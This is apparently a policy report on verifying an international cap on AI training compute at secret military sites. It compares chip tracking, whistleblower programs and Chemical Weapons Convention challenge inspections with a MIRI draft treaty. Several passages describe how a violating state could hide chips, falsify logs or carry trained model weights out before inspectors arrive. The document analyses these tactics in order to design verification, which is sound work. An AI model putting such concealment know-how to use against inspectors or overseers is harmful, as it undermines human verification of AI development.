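Scher and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. Their draft asks states to avoid housing AI chips with other computers but does not require it, because mixing them is common today. It also allows lighter inspections at declared sites that are sensitive for national security, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. These provisions don't help with a data center whose owner says it holds no AI chips, since it would have no routine monitoring. Evidence of chips there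 would have to come from tracing the chips or from someone who had been inside.

### Following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centers, because developers are learning to spread training over many sites, each of which may be too small to notice, and because few companies make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

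Inspectors can look for undeclared chips by subtracting the number they can account for at declared sites from the number that manufacturers' records show the country received. If the records show a million chips and inspectors can account for 950,000, then 50,000 are missing. Scher and colleagues expect this to work even against classified programs, because those programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

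The records are incomplete. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million chips would be enough for 200 sites with 5,000 chips each.

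Even much better records would leave room for cheating. A cluster of 5,000 chips is 0.025% of the world's stock, so an inventory that was 99.9% complete could miss four clusters that size. Chip tracking is therefore good for ruling out a very large secret program, but it could easily miss one just big enough to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

A military can make the subtraction harder by buying chips through shell companies or on the black market, which Scher and colleagues believe has already carried between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. It can also use older chips that nobody tracked. Above all, it can use domestically made chips, as China's armed forces may well do. Other states would then need access to the factories and their production records before the chips reached a base. Even a perfect subtraction would show only that chips are missing, and the inspecting state would still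 have to find them.

### Intercepted messages and spies

Orders for spare parts, travel bookings and conversations between technicians can reveal a secret cluster. Most of these communications take place while the site is being set up. A training run needs no connection to the outside world, because staff can bring in the data and the starting model on disks and carry the result out the same way. Classified networks usually have no link to the internet, and the people who work on them leave their phones outside.

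Koopmanschap and Barten give no size threshold for what interception can find, because interception depends on signals that concealment can suppress. A human agent can find out more, since a single technician with access could report where the chips are and what they are running, which no satellite can do.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, asked for a special inspection to investigate North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after governments gave it intelligence. But a government that learns of a cluster from a spy may be unable to report it, because the details could identify the source. The MIRI draft would create a division to receive such reports in confidence, and Scher and colleagues admit that it would have to convince intelligence services that the risk to their methods was small. Host states would probably also need convincing that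 the division would not be used to spy on them, because spies infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

The draft also forbids deliberate concealment that impedes other states' national technical means, a rule taken from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But concealment is normal at a military base. If the host puts a roof over a loading dock, it can say that the roof hides missiles, and this may be true. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering intelligence on activity inside military facilities may not be feasible. They count on insiders for this information, and rate whistleblower programs as very useful for international verification even for clusters as small as 16 chips.

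### Staff as witnesses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six largely separate layers of verification. Three use equipment on or near the chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. States could set up these three quickly because they need no new technology.

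Whistleblower programs work because large projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Some of the builders, guards, suppliers and accountants who never touch the model would also know about a hidden cluster. In the program that Baker and colleagues propose, the host regularly sends relevant employees to an office that the inspecting state has secured. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a long visit doesn't reveal an informant. Each employee uses a computer there to read the parts of the host's declaration that concern their own work. Neither government's representative can see the screen, and the employee can then privately tell the inspecting state if something is false.

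Interviewers try to catch people who do not want to talk by asking many employees an agreed set of narrow questions and looking for conflicting answers. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors would make this more reliable, but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

The more people who know about undeclared hardware, the more likely it is that one of them will disclose it. If, for illustration, each person has a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of 500 people does is 92%. With 20 people, that chance is under 10%, and it falls to 2% if careful vetting cuts each person's chance to 0.1%. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could confine the work to a small, vetted and closely watched group. They also expect automation to reduce the number of people that AI development needs.

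A military site is close to the worst case for these methods, which were designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A prohibited run could be over in days. The electricians and guards can sincerely believe that the cluster does intelligence analysis, because it usually does. Only the few people who start the run, and whoever ordered it, need to know that it is prohibited.

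Researchers' job changes could also point to undeclared hardware. Scher and colleagues propose that governments monitor where former AI researchers work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. If several researchers stopped publishing and took unspecified government jobs, the inspecting state would have reason to ask why. The military could try to avoid detection by training its own officers or by leaving the researchers on a company's payroll.

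### Cleared staff and the offer of asylum

The whistleblower idea comes from commercial regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their tips. These informants help their own government enforce its own law, but an intelligence officer who tells foreign inspectors about an undeclared cluster is giving state secrets to a foreign power, which is among the most serious crimes the officer could commit.

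The MIRI draft is meant to protect whistleblowers from that danger. It covers public officials, contractors and company staff, as well as family members who might suffer for the disclosure. Governments could not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them, and confidentiality agreements that blocked such reports would be void. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and member states would offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and secure transit.

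Scher and colleagues support the asylum offer with Cold War precedents. The CIA Act of 1949 allowed the United States to admit up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. These precedents show that states like to receive other countries' experts, but not that a state will agree in advance to let its own experts leave, as the draft requires.

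A government would almost certainly not accept these whistleblower protections for its intelligence officers as written. An officer who knows about a hidden cluster also knows other secrets, which the country granting asylum would want to learn. A hostile service could recruit an officer for ordinary spying and then use the treaty to get the officer out. The officer's own government could not easily refuse, because the draft counts mistreatment of a whistleblower as a violation.

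Interviews raise a similar difficulty, starting with the choice of whom to interview. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state could check whether the host has sent the right people by looking at their publications and social media. Intelligence officers usually have neither, and a list of who works at a secret site would itself be valuable to foreign intelligence services. The MIRI draft lets the researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. An officer is unlikely to admit to a treaty violation with a government minder in the room, so the private meetings that Baker and colleagues propose would be more useful but harder for a government to accept.

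A narrower channel for employee disclosures might work. Baker and colleagues propose limiting each employee to disclosing very little information and letting both governments agree on the questions. For cleared staff, this could shrink to a single yes-or-no question: do you know of AI chips that are missing from your government's declaration? A yes would reveal no location or mission. The host could still punish anyone it suspected, so the answers would have to be anonymous, which would also make them easy to dismiss. One yes among 300 answers might come from an honest officer, a confused one or a foreign agent. It would still give the inspecting state a reason to recheck the chip records and satellite images, though it would not show which base to visit.

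## Challenge inspections: getting into a suspected site at short notice

Once satellite images, missing chips or an informant draw attention to a base, the inspecting state has to get people inside before the host can clear it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical arms since 1997, has the most detailed procedure for this. The MIRI treaty draft copies parts of that procedure, but some of its changes would make secret American and Chinese sites much harder to enter.

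### The chemical weapons procedure

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including on military bases. Members should first try to settle their doubts by asking the other state for an explanation, which it must give within 10 days, but they can go straight to an inspection.

The requesting state sends its request to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, and to the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The request must specify the host state, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation, with the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can withhold the site's location until the OPCW is ready to notify the host.

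The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes out of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the host may take part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them do not vote to stop it.

The OPCW must name the site to the host at least 12 hours before the inspection team arrives. The rest of the timetable is in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The table below assumes the shortest possible notice and a host that uses all the time the treaty gives it.

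| Hours after notice | Hours after the team's arrival | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | 0 | The team reaches the point of entry |
| 24 | 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | 24 | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 48 | 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter, and the team starts watching the exits |
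| 120 | 108 | The host lets the team in |
| 204 | 192 | The team leaves, after at most 84 hours inside |

Most of the delay comes from bargaining over the perimeter, the line around the area that inspectors may enter. The requesting state must draw this line at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the host objects, it must propose a line that encloses the whole requested area. The two sides can argue for 24 hours at the airport and another 72 hours at the site. If they still disagree, the host's line becomes final, but the host must still admit inspectors to the requested area, so it gains mainly time and distance by arguing. The delays are shorter at plants the host has declared, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and the briefing before entry can last at most three hours.

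While they wait, inspectors may film the exits, search departing vehicles within negotiated limits, and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. They may not search people who leave, or their private cars. Someone could therefore carry out a trained AI model on a drive in their pocket, though the rule is reasonable for nerve agent stored in drums. Once the team is inside, managed access limits what it can see.

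No national of either state may serve on the team. The requesting state can send an observer, and the final report must record any refusal by the host to admit the observer. The team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of its return. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to remove unrelated secrets. The final version is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Council decides whether the host broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, the requesting state may have to pay some of the cost.

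### Why nobody has used it

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although states have suspected one another of violations. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and that Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

Tucker edited the proceedings of a workshop where 28 experts simulated an inspection. Tucker expected the timing of the first inspection request to depend on politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear of retaliation.

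Requesting a challenge inspection is politically difficult because it publicly accuses another government. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, complained that some members wrongly treated the procedure as an abuse of power. A request must also include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose a spy. Retaliation is easy because the treaty sets no limit on the number of requests, so a government that demands entry to a rival's base may soon have to open one of its own.

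The likely findings may also discourage governments from requesting an inspection. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, and more likely to find a pattern of anomalies. A guilty host with five days to prepare might hide all the evidence, and could then cite the report as proof of innocence. Tucker also warned that a badly executed first inspection could damage the treaty's credibility, which gives governments a reason to wait for a perfect case that they may never get.

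In the workshop's scenario, the OPCW needed 30 inspectors for a chemical complex of about 700 acres. Two airlines flew there daily, but each had only ten free seats per flight, so the full team could not arrive until the second day. By the time of the workshop, eight countries had held trial inspections, all with teams of about ten.

Governments also had alternatives to challenge inspections. After the nerve agent attack on Khan Sheikhoun in Syria in 2017, an OPCW fact-finding team supervised autopsies on bodies brought to Turkey and called the evidence "incontrovertible", according to The Century Foundation. The team didn't need to enter a Syrian base to reach this conclusion. In April 2018, a coalition led by the United States responded to another suspected attack with airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that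 the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

A more optimistic explanation is that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating, but nobody can test this because the procedure has never been used. Of the other explanations, fear of retaliation seems the most relevant to AI, because the United States and China both have classified computing centers that they would not want to open. American officials had the same fear in 1987.

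### "Anywhere, anytime" and the return visit

The United States came up with the idea of challenge inspections without a right of refusal. Vice President George Bush proposed them for the chemical treaty in Geneva in 1984, which shocked other governments, according to Smithson in *Still Rudderless*. Until then, states had monitored arms control agreements only with their own satellites and spies.

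The United States made a similar proposal for the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but backed away from it within a few months. On March 12, 1987, its negotiators formally proposed short-notice inspections of declared missile facilities and of "suspect sites", according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988). Each side then expected to keep missiles carrying a total of 100 warheads, and a legal stock of missiles could have helped hide an illegal one.

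To the Americans' surprise, the Soviet government accepted. In April, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered US secretary of state George Shultz an inspection system that went further than the United States was prepared to go, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

American officials now had to consider having Soviet inspectors in their own plants. Time reported in 1987 that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the plan for inspections at 24 hours' notice because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. Some hard-liners had liked the proposal only because they expected Moscow to reject it. A Pentagon official told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, said the prospect was dividing the American intelligence agencies, according to Air & Space Forces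 Magazine's *In Focus*.

By the end of August the United States had softened its demands. It told the public that it no longer needed the inspections because the Soviets had agreed to scrap every missile of this class and no legal factories or launch sites would remain. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's paper, then secret, gives another reason. Any right of inspection would be reciprocal, so the government had weighed the benefits against giving the Soviets access to sensitive American facilities and private property, and decided to ask for less.

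Both reasons are believable. A total ban is easier to check than a limit because a single missile anywhere proves a violation, but a ban does not make hidden missiles easier to find. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* conceded that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had hidden no missiles. Such a guarantee would have required inspections anytime and anywhere, with no possibility of refusal.

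The final treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the five after that, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. All of them took place at sites named in the treaty. An AI agreement on this model would let inspectors return to declared data centers but not enter an undeclared cluster.

### How the MIRI draft differs

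Scher and colleagues base the challenge inspections in Article X of their draft on the chemical treaty, but change nearly every detail.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an inspection | Three-quarters of the Council, without the two states concerned | Any single member of the Council |
| Latest time for access | 108 hours after the team arrives in the country | 24 hours after the Council approves |
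| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each state |
| Inspectors | OPCW staff, with no nationals of either state | People whom both states have approved |
| Searches at the exits | Vehicles, except private cars | People and vehicles |

The shorter deadline and the searches of people suit AI much better. Both sides must approve the inspectors, which could be slow if a host rejects one name after another, so the draft has the treaty's technical body keep lists of approved inspectors.

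The voting rule is the main problem for secret sites. The draft's Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus. No rule excludes a member from voting on an inspection of its own territory. Either country could therefore block any inspection of its own bases or an ally's. Britain or Russia would gain the same power if it joined the Council.

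The procedure would work when the United States and China both suspected a third country, but it would fail between the two of them, and they have the most AI chips and the most reason to suspect each other.

Requiring consensus would also give the suspected country advance warning. The 24 hours start when the Council approves an inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for the Council to decide. If the suspected base is in China, a Chinese representative will hear the evidence and could raise objections while people at the base clear it out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the host country might not learn the location until 12 hours before the inspection team lands.

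Scher and colleagues say they designed the Council to reflect geopolitical realities, and it is hard to imagine either power joining a treaty that let others decide who enters its bases. They also call challenge inspections a critical function of the agreement, because rivals might cheat without a credible threat of detection, but the veto removes much of that threat.

Their partial answer is for the United States and China each to run an independent verification effort using its own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both countries all its declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, unfiltered. American and Chinese inspectors would also be present at declared sites where anyone wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, and the run could not start without written approval from both.

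Independent verification efforts help a lot at declared sites, where the inspecting state would lose little from a blocked challenge inspection if routine monitoring continued. They help much less with a hidden cluster. None of them includes a right to enter an undeclared base, so the inspecting state would be left with satellites, chip records and informants, the same sources that made it want an inspection.

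Negotiators could copy the chemical treaty's voting rule, but if the United States and China were the council's only members, neither could vote in a dispute between them. Nobody could then stop a request until the limit of 20 inspections a year was reached, which is close to what the United States refused to accept in 1987. A larger council with neutral members could vote, but neither power is likely to let neutral states judge requests to enter its intelligence centers. A compromise might let each side make two or three of its 20 inspections a year without the Council's approval. Even this would be a big concession, and the talks on a nuclear test ban broke down over numbers about as small.

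The yearly limit protects a host from harassment, but a host could exploit it by making innocent sites look suspicious. If 100 bases look equally suspicious and one of them holds a cluster, 20 inspections in the first year would have a 20% chance of finding it, though better intelligence would improve those odds.

### Would inspectors arrive in time?

The imaginary military site could reach the draft's training ceiling in 2.3 days, or about 56 hours. If the host started a training run of that size when it received notice of a challenge inspection, then on the chemical treaty's timetable the run would finish eight hours after the inspectors reached the fence and 64 hours before the host had to let them in.

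Inspectors who entered within the MIRI draft's 24 hours could interrupt this run, which would have used only about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP by then. But the draft's ceiling for further training of an existing model is 10^23 FLOP, and the site would pass that in 5.6 hours. An intelligence agency that wanted to adapt a model to its own files could use about four times that limit before the inspectors entered.

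A sensible government would do any prohibited training before it received notice of an inspection, probably weeks before anyone became suspicious. Even if the inspecting state detected a run in progress, it would have to get the Council's approval and its team into the site before the run ended. Travel alone could take much of that time. The draft suggests placing declared clusters within 12 hours' journey of an international airport, but a hidden one could be anywhere.

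Challenge inspections would therefore mostly find what a violator had left behind. The main evidence would be the chips, the logs of what they ran, and the weights of the trained model. The time a host would need to remove each one depends on the site, but rough assumptions allow an estimate.

The site's chips, equivalent to 5,000 H100s, are in 625 servers. If two technicians take half an hour to disconnect a server and load it onto a truck, 20 pairs could empty the building in about 16 hours. Under the chemical treaty, the host may have up to 24 hours after the notice to start recording departing vehicles, so the last truck could leave unrecorded. The MIRI draft would let foreign officials search vehicles as soon as the Council approves the inspection, but their embassy might be a day's drive away. In the meantime, the inspecting state would surely watch the base by satellite, and the host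 would have trouble explaining a line of trucks.

Chips are the best evidence at an undeclared site because having more than 16 H100-equivalents there is already a violation, so inspectors would not need to prove that anyone had trained a model. If the host moved the chips, it would have to find another building with enough power and cooling, and it would leave behind empty racks, cables and cooling equipment for 6 megawatts. At a declared site the chips are legal, but under the draft a state must give 14 days' notice before moving any of them, and the draft's technical body must approve the move.

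A computing center's logs record which programs ran, when, and on how many chips. An administrator could delete them in minutes, but the storage, network, cooling and power systems usually keep related records, and a weekend missing from all of them would look suspicious. Inventing consistent false records would take longer, perhaps days. A government that planned its violation could prepare them in advance, and then even a short deadline for access would not help. The electricity company may have a separate copy of the power record, unless the base generates its own power.

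The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 100 gigabytes. A drive that writes one gigabyte per second could copy them in less than two minutes. If the host encrypts its disks, it can then make the original unreadable within seconds by destroying the key. The chemical treaty's rules would let an employee walk out with the drive. The MIRI draft would let foreign officials search that employee, but they could hardly read every drive that leaves an intelligence center without seeing the center's secrets. The host could also avoid exit searches by sending the copy over a military network.

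The model is the most direct proof of illegal training, but it is also the easiest evidence to remove, while the hardware is the hardest. Challenge inspections are therefore much more useful for finding a hidden cluster than for showing that a declared one did forbidden work last month. At a declared site, equipment that was already recording before the suspicion arose would be far more useful than a fast team of inspectors.

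Negotiators could also require the host to switch off a suspected site's AI chips as soon as it receives notice. The MIRI draft already requires this when the technical body cannot verify how a state uses its chips. The shutdown would stop any run in progress, and the inspecting state might be able to confirm it from outside by the drop in heat. But an intelligence center would also lose its AI analysis, and a rival could request an inspection just before a military operation to cause that loss. Armed forces would probably refuse such a rule for this reason.

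### Refusals

Under the chemical treaty, a host cannot lawfully refuse a challenge inspection that the Council has not blocked. It may restrict access to protect national security, but it must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way, and it may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The final report includes the inspectors' assessment of how much access and cooperation they received. If the Council finds a violation, it can recommend sanctions and take the matter to the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so either could refuse an inspection and suffer mainly damage to its reputation.

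Hosts can also obstruct inspectors without denying them access. Smithson describes an early routine inspection in the United States to which OPCW inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their American escorts would not lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby store, because it was not on the list of approved equipment. Another time, officials turned back equipment because the paperwork used a different name for its sealing tape. Relations improved later, and both sides admitted mistakes. But inspectors at a computing center would depend on specialized electronics and have a lot to check in 84 hours, and a dispute over one cable could use up a day of that time.

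Under the MIRI draft, a member of the Council can refuse an inspection by voting no, without breaking any rule. A state would be in breach only if it denied access after the Council had approved an inspection. If that state were the United States or China, it could also veto any finding against itself.

That leaves Article XII of the draft, on "protective actions". A state with credible evidence that another is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement may act to stop it, and the draft treats any unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to develop superintelligence. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, and member states promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

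The combination looks dangerous because a state that cannot get inspectors into a base may still attack it, on evidence that an inspection might have shown to be wrong. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing campaign that followed Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors, as a precedent for protective actions. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by then and was mainly hiding how it protected Saddam Hussein. The United States and China are both nuclear powers, so each would be reluctant to bomb the other's bases. If one blocked an inspection, the other would more likely start secret training of its own, and the agreement would collapse without a formal breach.

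### Unclear findings

An inspection that finds nothing may be only weak evidence that a site is clean. Suppose the inspecting state thinks there is a 50% chance that a base holds a hidden cluster. If a guilty host would manage to remove the evidence 80% of the time, a clean inspection should lower the estimate only to 44%. If the host would manage it just 10% of the time, the estimate should fall to 9%. These invented numbers show why the hours between notice and entry matter even to an honest host, since a clean result would clear it of suspicion if it had no time to hide anything.

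Many findings would be ambiguous. Inspectors might find an empty hall with cooling for 6 megawatts, which the host says it built for a weather computer that never arrived. They might find three days missing from the logs of a declared cluster, which the host blames on maintenance. Either could easily happen at an honest military site. In the British government's trial inspections, which Tucker's proceedings summarize, inspectors learned to follow audit trails, look for anomalies and ask the host to explain them. For the missing three days, inspectors could ask for repair invoices, staff rosters and the electricity record, and check whether they agreed.

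Under the chemical treaty, 41 states then judge the explanation, while the MIRI draft leaves this to a council that would usually include the accused state. A state that was still unsatisfied could raise a formal concern, which the other state must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. The hypothetical site could complete two prohibited runs in that time.

A more detailed report would make such disputes easier to judge. "No chips found" is weaker evidence if the host kept two of the five buildings closed than if the team searched them all. The chemical treaty's requirement to describe the access that inspectors received would therefore be worth copying, but the MIRI draft's article on challenge inspections does not include it.

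## Managed access: limiting what inspectors see once inside

Once inspectors enter a site, the host state can still limit what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this managed access, and Britain has rehearsed it at some of its most secret military buildings. The rehearsals went fairly well, largely because inspectors looking for nerve gas don't need to examine computers, which inspectors at an AI data center would have to check.

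### What the chemical treaty allows

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, gives seven examples of how a host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment
- cover sensitive computers and electronic systems
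- log off computers and switch off devices that show data
- limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's lists, or of what they break down into
- let inspectors choose a set share of the buildings, or of the space inside a sensitive building, and show them only that share
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site

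The host may propose other methods, and the two sides negotiate which ones to use in each place. According to Tucker, the host can use a method only if the inspectors agree to it. But the treaty also gives the host the right to take any measures necessary to protect national security, so a host that won't compromise can probably make the final decision about a particular room.

Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive procedures they find acceptable. They may record only facts related to the suspected violation and may not keep unrelated material.

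A host that restricts access must still offer other proof that it is complying. The treaty suggests lifting part of a cover, or letting inspectors look into a closed room from its entrance. For example, a host could open the door of a storeroom so that inspectors can see it holds only radios. If the host offers too little, the inspectors cannot force their way in and can only report that its efforts fell short.

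### Rehearsals at British nuclear sites

The minister William Waldegrave told Parliament in June 1989 that Britain believed it was the first country to hold trial inspections of this kind (Hansard, 1989). By November 1990, Britain had completed six in two years, all at government-owned facilities. Archie Hamilton, a defense minister, said the aim was to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its secrets, particularly at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990).

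*Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), by a technical adviser to the British delegation at the treaty talks, describes two of these trials, one of them at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts did not want to reveal what all the bunkers held, so they let the inspectors enter only 20% of them, but the inspectors chose which ones. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited while the hosts covered the sensitive features, and checks on everyone who went in or out ensured that nobody removed anything.

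The other site designed and made components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about 40 zones, which did not always follow the internal walls, and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them to see. The hosts covered many of the objects inside, each too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. In some very sensitive zones, they offered a choice of smaller sub-zones. Cooper reports that the team, which included a nuclear scientist, could not work out the building's purpose or how much material it handled.

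The British adopted random selection because inspectors in their early trials had to fight for each bit of access, and if they finally got into a building and found it empty, they usually became more suspicious. Random selection let inspectors choose, which gave them the initiative.

Cooper argues that because the hosts could not have predicted which zones the inspectors would choose, there were almost certainly no chemical weapons in any zone. This seems too strong. Inspectors who enter eight of 40 zones have only a 20% chance of finding a violation that occupies a single zone. If it occupies five zones, they have a 69% chance of entering at least one of them. If the inspectors may then see only 20% of the sub-zones, the chance of finding a single hidden object falls to 4%. A 20% risk of exposure might deter a cautious government from cheating, but it would do little to reassure other governments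 that suspect a violation.

The experts in Tucker's workshop had similar doubts about a scenario in which inspectors entered five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. They thought random selection worked best for places that look alike and have the same purpose, such as a row of bunkers. Several wanted the inspectors to walk through the laboratory first, with all the doors open, and then choose which rooms to enter.

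Cooper also advises the host to decide, before any inspection, the smallest part of each missile, aircraft or room that it has to hide. It can then begin with a restrictive offer and allow more access until it reaches that limit. John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarized the lessons of the trials for Tucker's workshop, and the first was that a host can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Walker also warned that hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors feel they were being led.

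These trials are good evidence that a host can protect secrets even at a nuclear weapons factory, but weaker evidence that inspectors would catch cheating, because Cooper describes no trial in which the hosts hid a violation for inspectors to find. The British government also wanted the treaty to succeed. France was more cautious and held its first practice inspection, in June 1990, at an army ammunition depot that it called "not particularly sensitive", according to the bulletin that published Cooper's article.

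Britain later admitted real inspectors to its defense sites. Between April 1997, when the treaty took effect, and June 1999, the OPCW made 28 routine inspections in Britain, 19 of them at current or former defense facilities. All were successful, according to the minister Doug Henderson in Hansard (1999).

Britain and Norway later rehearsed managed access for nuclear disarmament. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported on three years of joint work, with the nongovernmental organization VERTIC as an independent observer. The exercises took place in a mock "Atomic Weapons Laboratory" in the fictional country of Torland. The two countries swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the state without nuclear weapons (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012).

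A similar rehearsal for AI should be fairly cheap, since a mock intelligence center would need only a few rented servers, some invented files and a fence. American and Chinese officials could take turns as the host.

### When the computers are the evidence

A chemical weapon contains a physical substance that inspectors can detect without reading files. Cooper mentions X-rays, ultrasound and neutron analysis as ways to find out what is inside a munition. The host can therefore switch off every screen in the building without preventing the inspection.

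The hypothetical site's 625 servers hold the chips, the programs and the results. A server training a prohibited model looks much like one sorting intercepted messages. If the host covers the servers and logs them off, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, inspectors will have almost nothing left to inspect.

Inspectors at a chemical plant have already met a small version of this problem. In a Belgian trial reported to the Conference on Disarmament (1989), the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, two scientists and a diplomat spent a day at a plant that made various chemicals in batches. They found that they could not use the plant's computer to check for undeclared chemicals, because it identified chemicals by code number and could return "not present" for a nonsense code. To be certain, they would have had to check the whole warehouse, which was virtually impossible in the time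 they had.

The Belgian report also warned that an operator could work offline on a computerized laboratory instrument and show inspectors a completely different result. It therefore recommended that at least one inspector be a trained analytical chemist.

Such tricks are easier in a data center, where the host controls both the software that does the work and the software that records it. Inspectors who search the logs for training runs will find none if the host has labeled them "maintenance". An AI inspectorate would need many experts in forensic computing to detect this. The OPCW would have struggled, because it did not recruit such experts in 2002, according to Tucker.

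### Which methods carry over

| Method in the chemical treaty | Would it work at a data center? |
|---|---|
| Removing papers | Yes, because the main evidence is in the machines |
| Covering displays and unrelated equipment | Yes, if the host can show that the covers hide no AI chips |
| Covering computers | Not for the AI servers |
| Logging off computers | Not for the AI servers, because it can stop the work under inspection |
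| Limiting sample analysis | Not yet, because inspectors have no agreed test for prohibited computing |
| Random selection | Yes for counting hardware, but only partly for checking what it did |
| Admitting only some inspectors | Yes, especially for reading logs |

The British could leave small objects covered because chemical munitions need space. This rule would not help inspectors find a trained model, which doesn't need space. It works better for AI servers, which are bulky and need a lot of electricity. At the imaginary site, 16 H100s would need about 20 kilowatts, including cooling. Inspectors could leave a cabinet covered if its cable and circuit breaker were too small to supply even one AI server. They would have to lower this power limit over time as chips became more efficient.

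Logging off computers needs more care at an AI site than at a chemical plant, where turning off a display doesn't change what is in the tanks. Logging off can end a computer's programs and clear its working memory, which might hold the best evidence of a run in progress. An AI agreement should let the host switch off the screens but require it to leave the AI servers running.

Limiting what sample analysis reveals requires a list of banned substances and an instrument that recognizes them. The OPCW's instruments use "blinding" software, which has five levels and hides part of the result. At the strictest level, the instrument reports only whether the sample contains a chemical from Schedule 1, one of the treaty's three lists. Participants at Tucker's workshop heard that the chemist then cannot tell whether the match is exact, or even whether the machine is working. The workshop's alternative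 was to analyze the sample in front of the host and show the full results.

AI has no equivalent of a banned substance. Under a cap on training compute, a prohibited training run may differ from a permitted one only in its total number of operations, which a sample from a single moment would not show.

### A managed visit to the imaginary site

Suppose the inspecting state suspects that the site carried out a prohibited training run last month. The host admits eight inspectors for 84 hours, under rules like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

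Before the inspectors enter, the analysts lock away their papers, turn off their screens and go home. The inspectors receive a scale plan of the buildings, walk through the offices to check that there are no servers, and do not inspect that part of the site any further. The host reveals the layout of its buildings but little else.

In the server hall, covers hide the labels that name programs and networks. Three cabinets are completely covered. The host says they contain code-breaking equipment and shows that their cables could not power an AI server. The inspectors count 625 servers, choose 125 for the host's technicians to open, and count the chips inside. Four pairs of inspectors, spending 20 minutes on each server, would finish in about ten and a half hours. They could then be fairly confident that the hall holds as many chips as the host declared.

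The inspectors next ask what the chips did last month. The host refuses to hand over the logs because they show mission names and the nights when the analysts were busiest, so it has to offer other proof.

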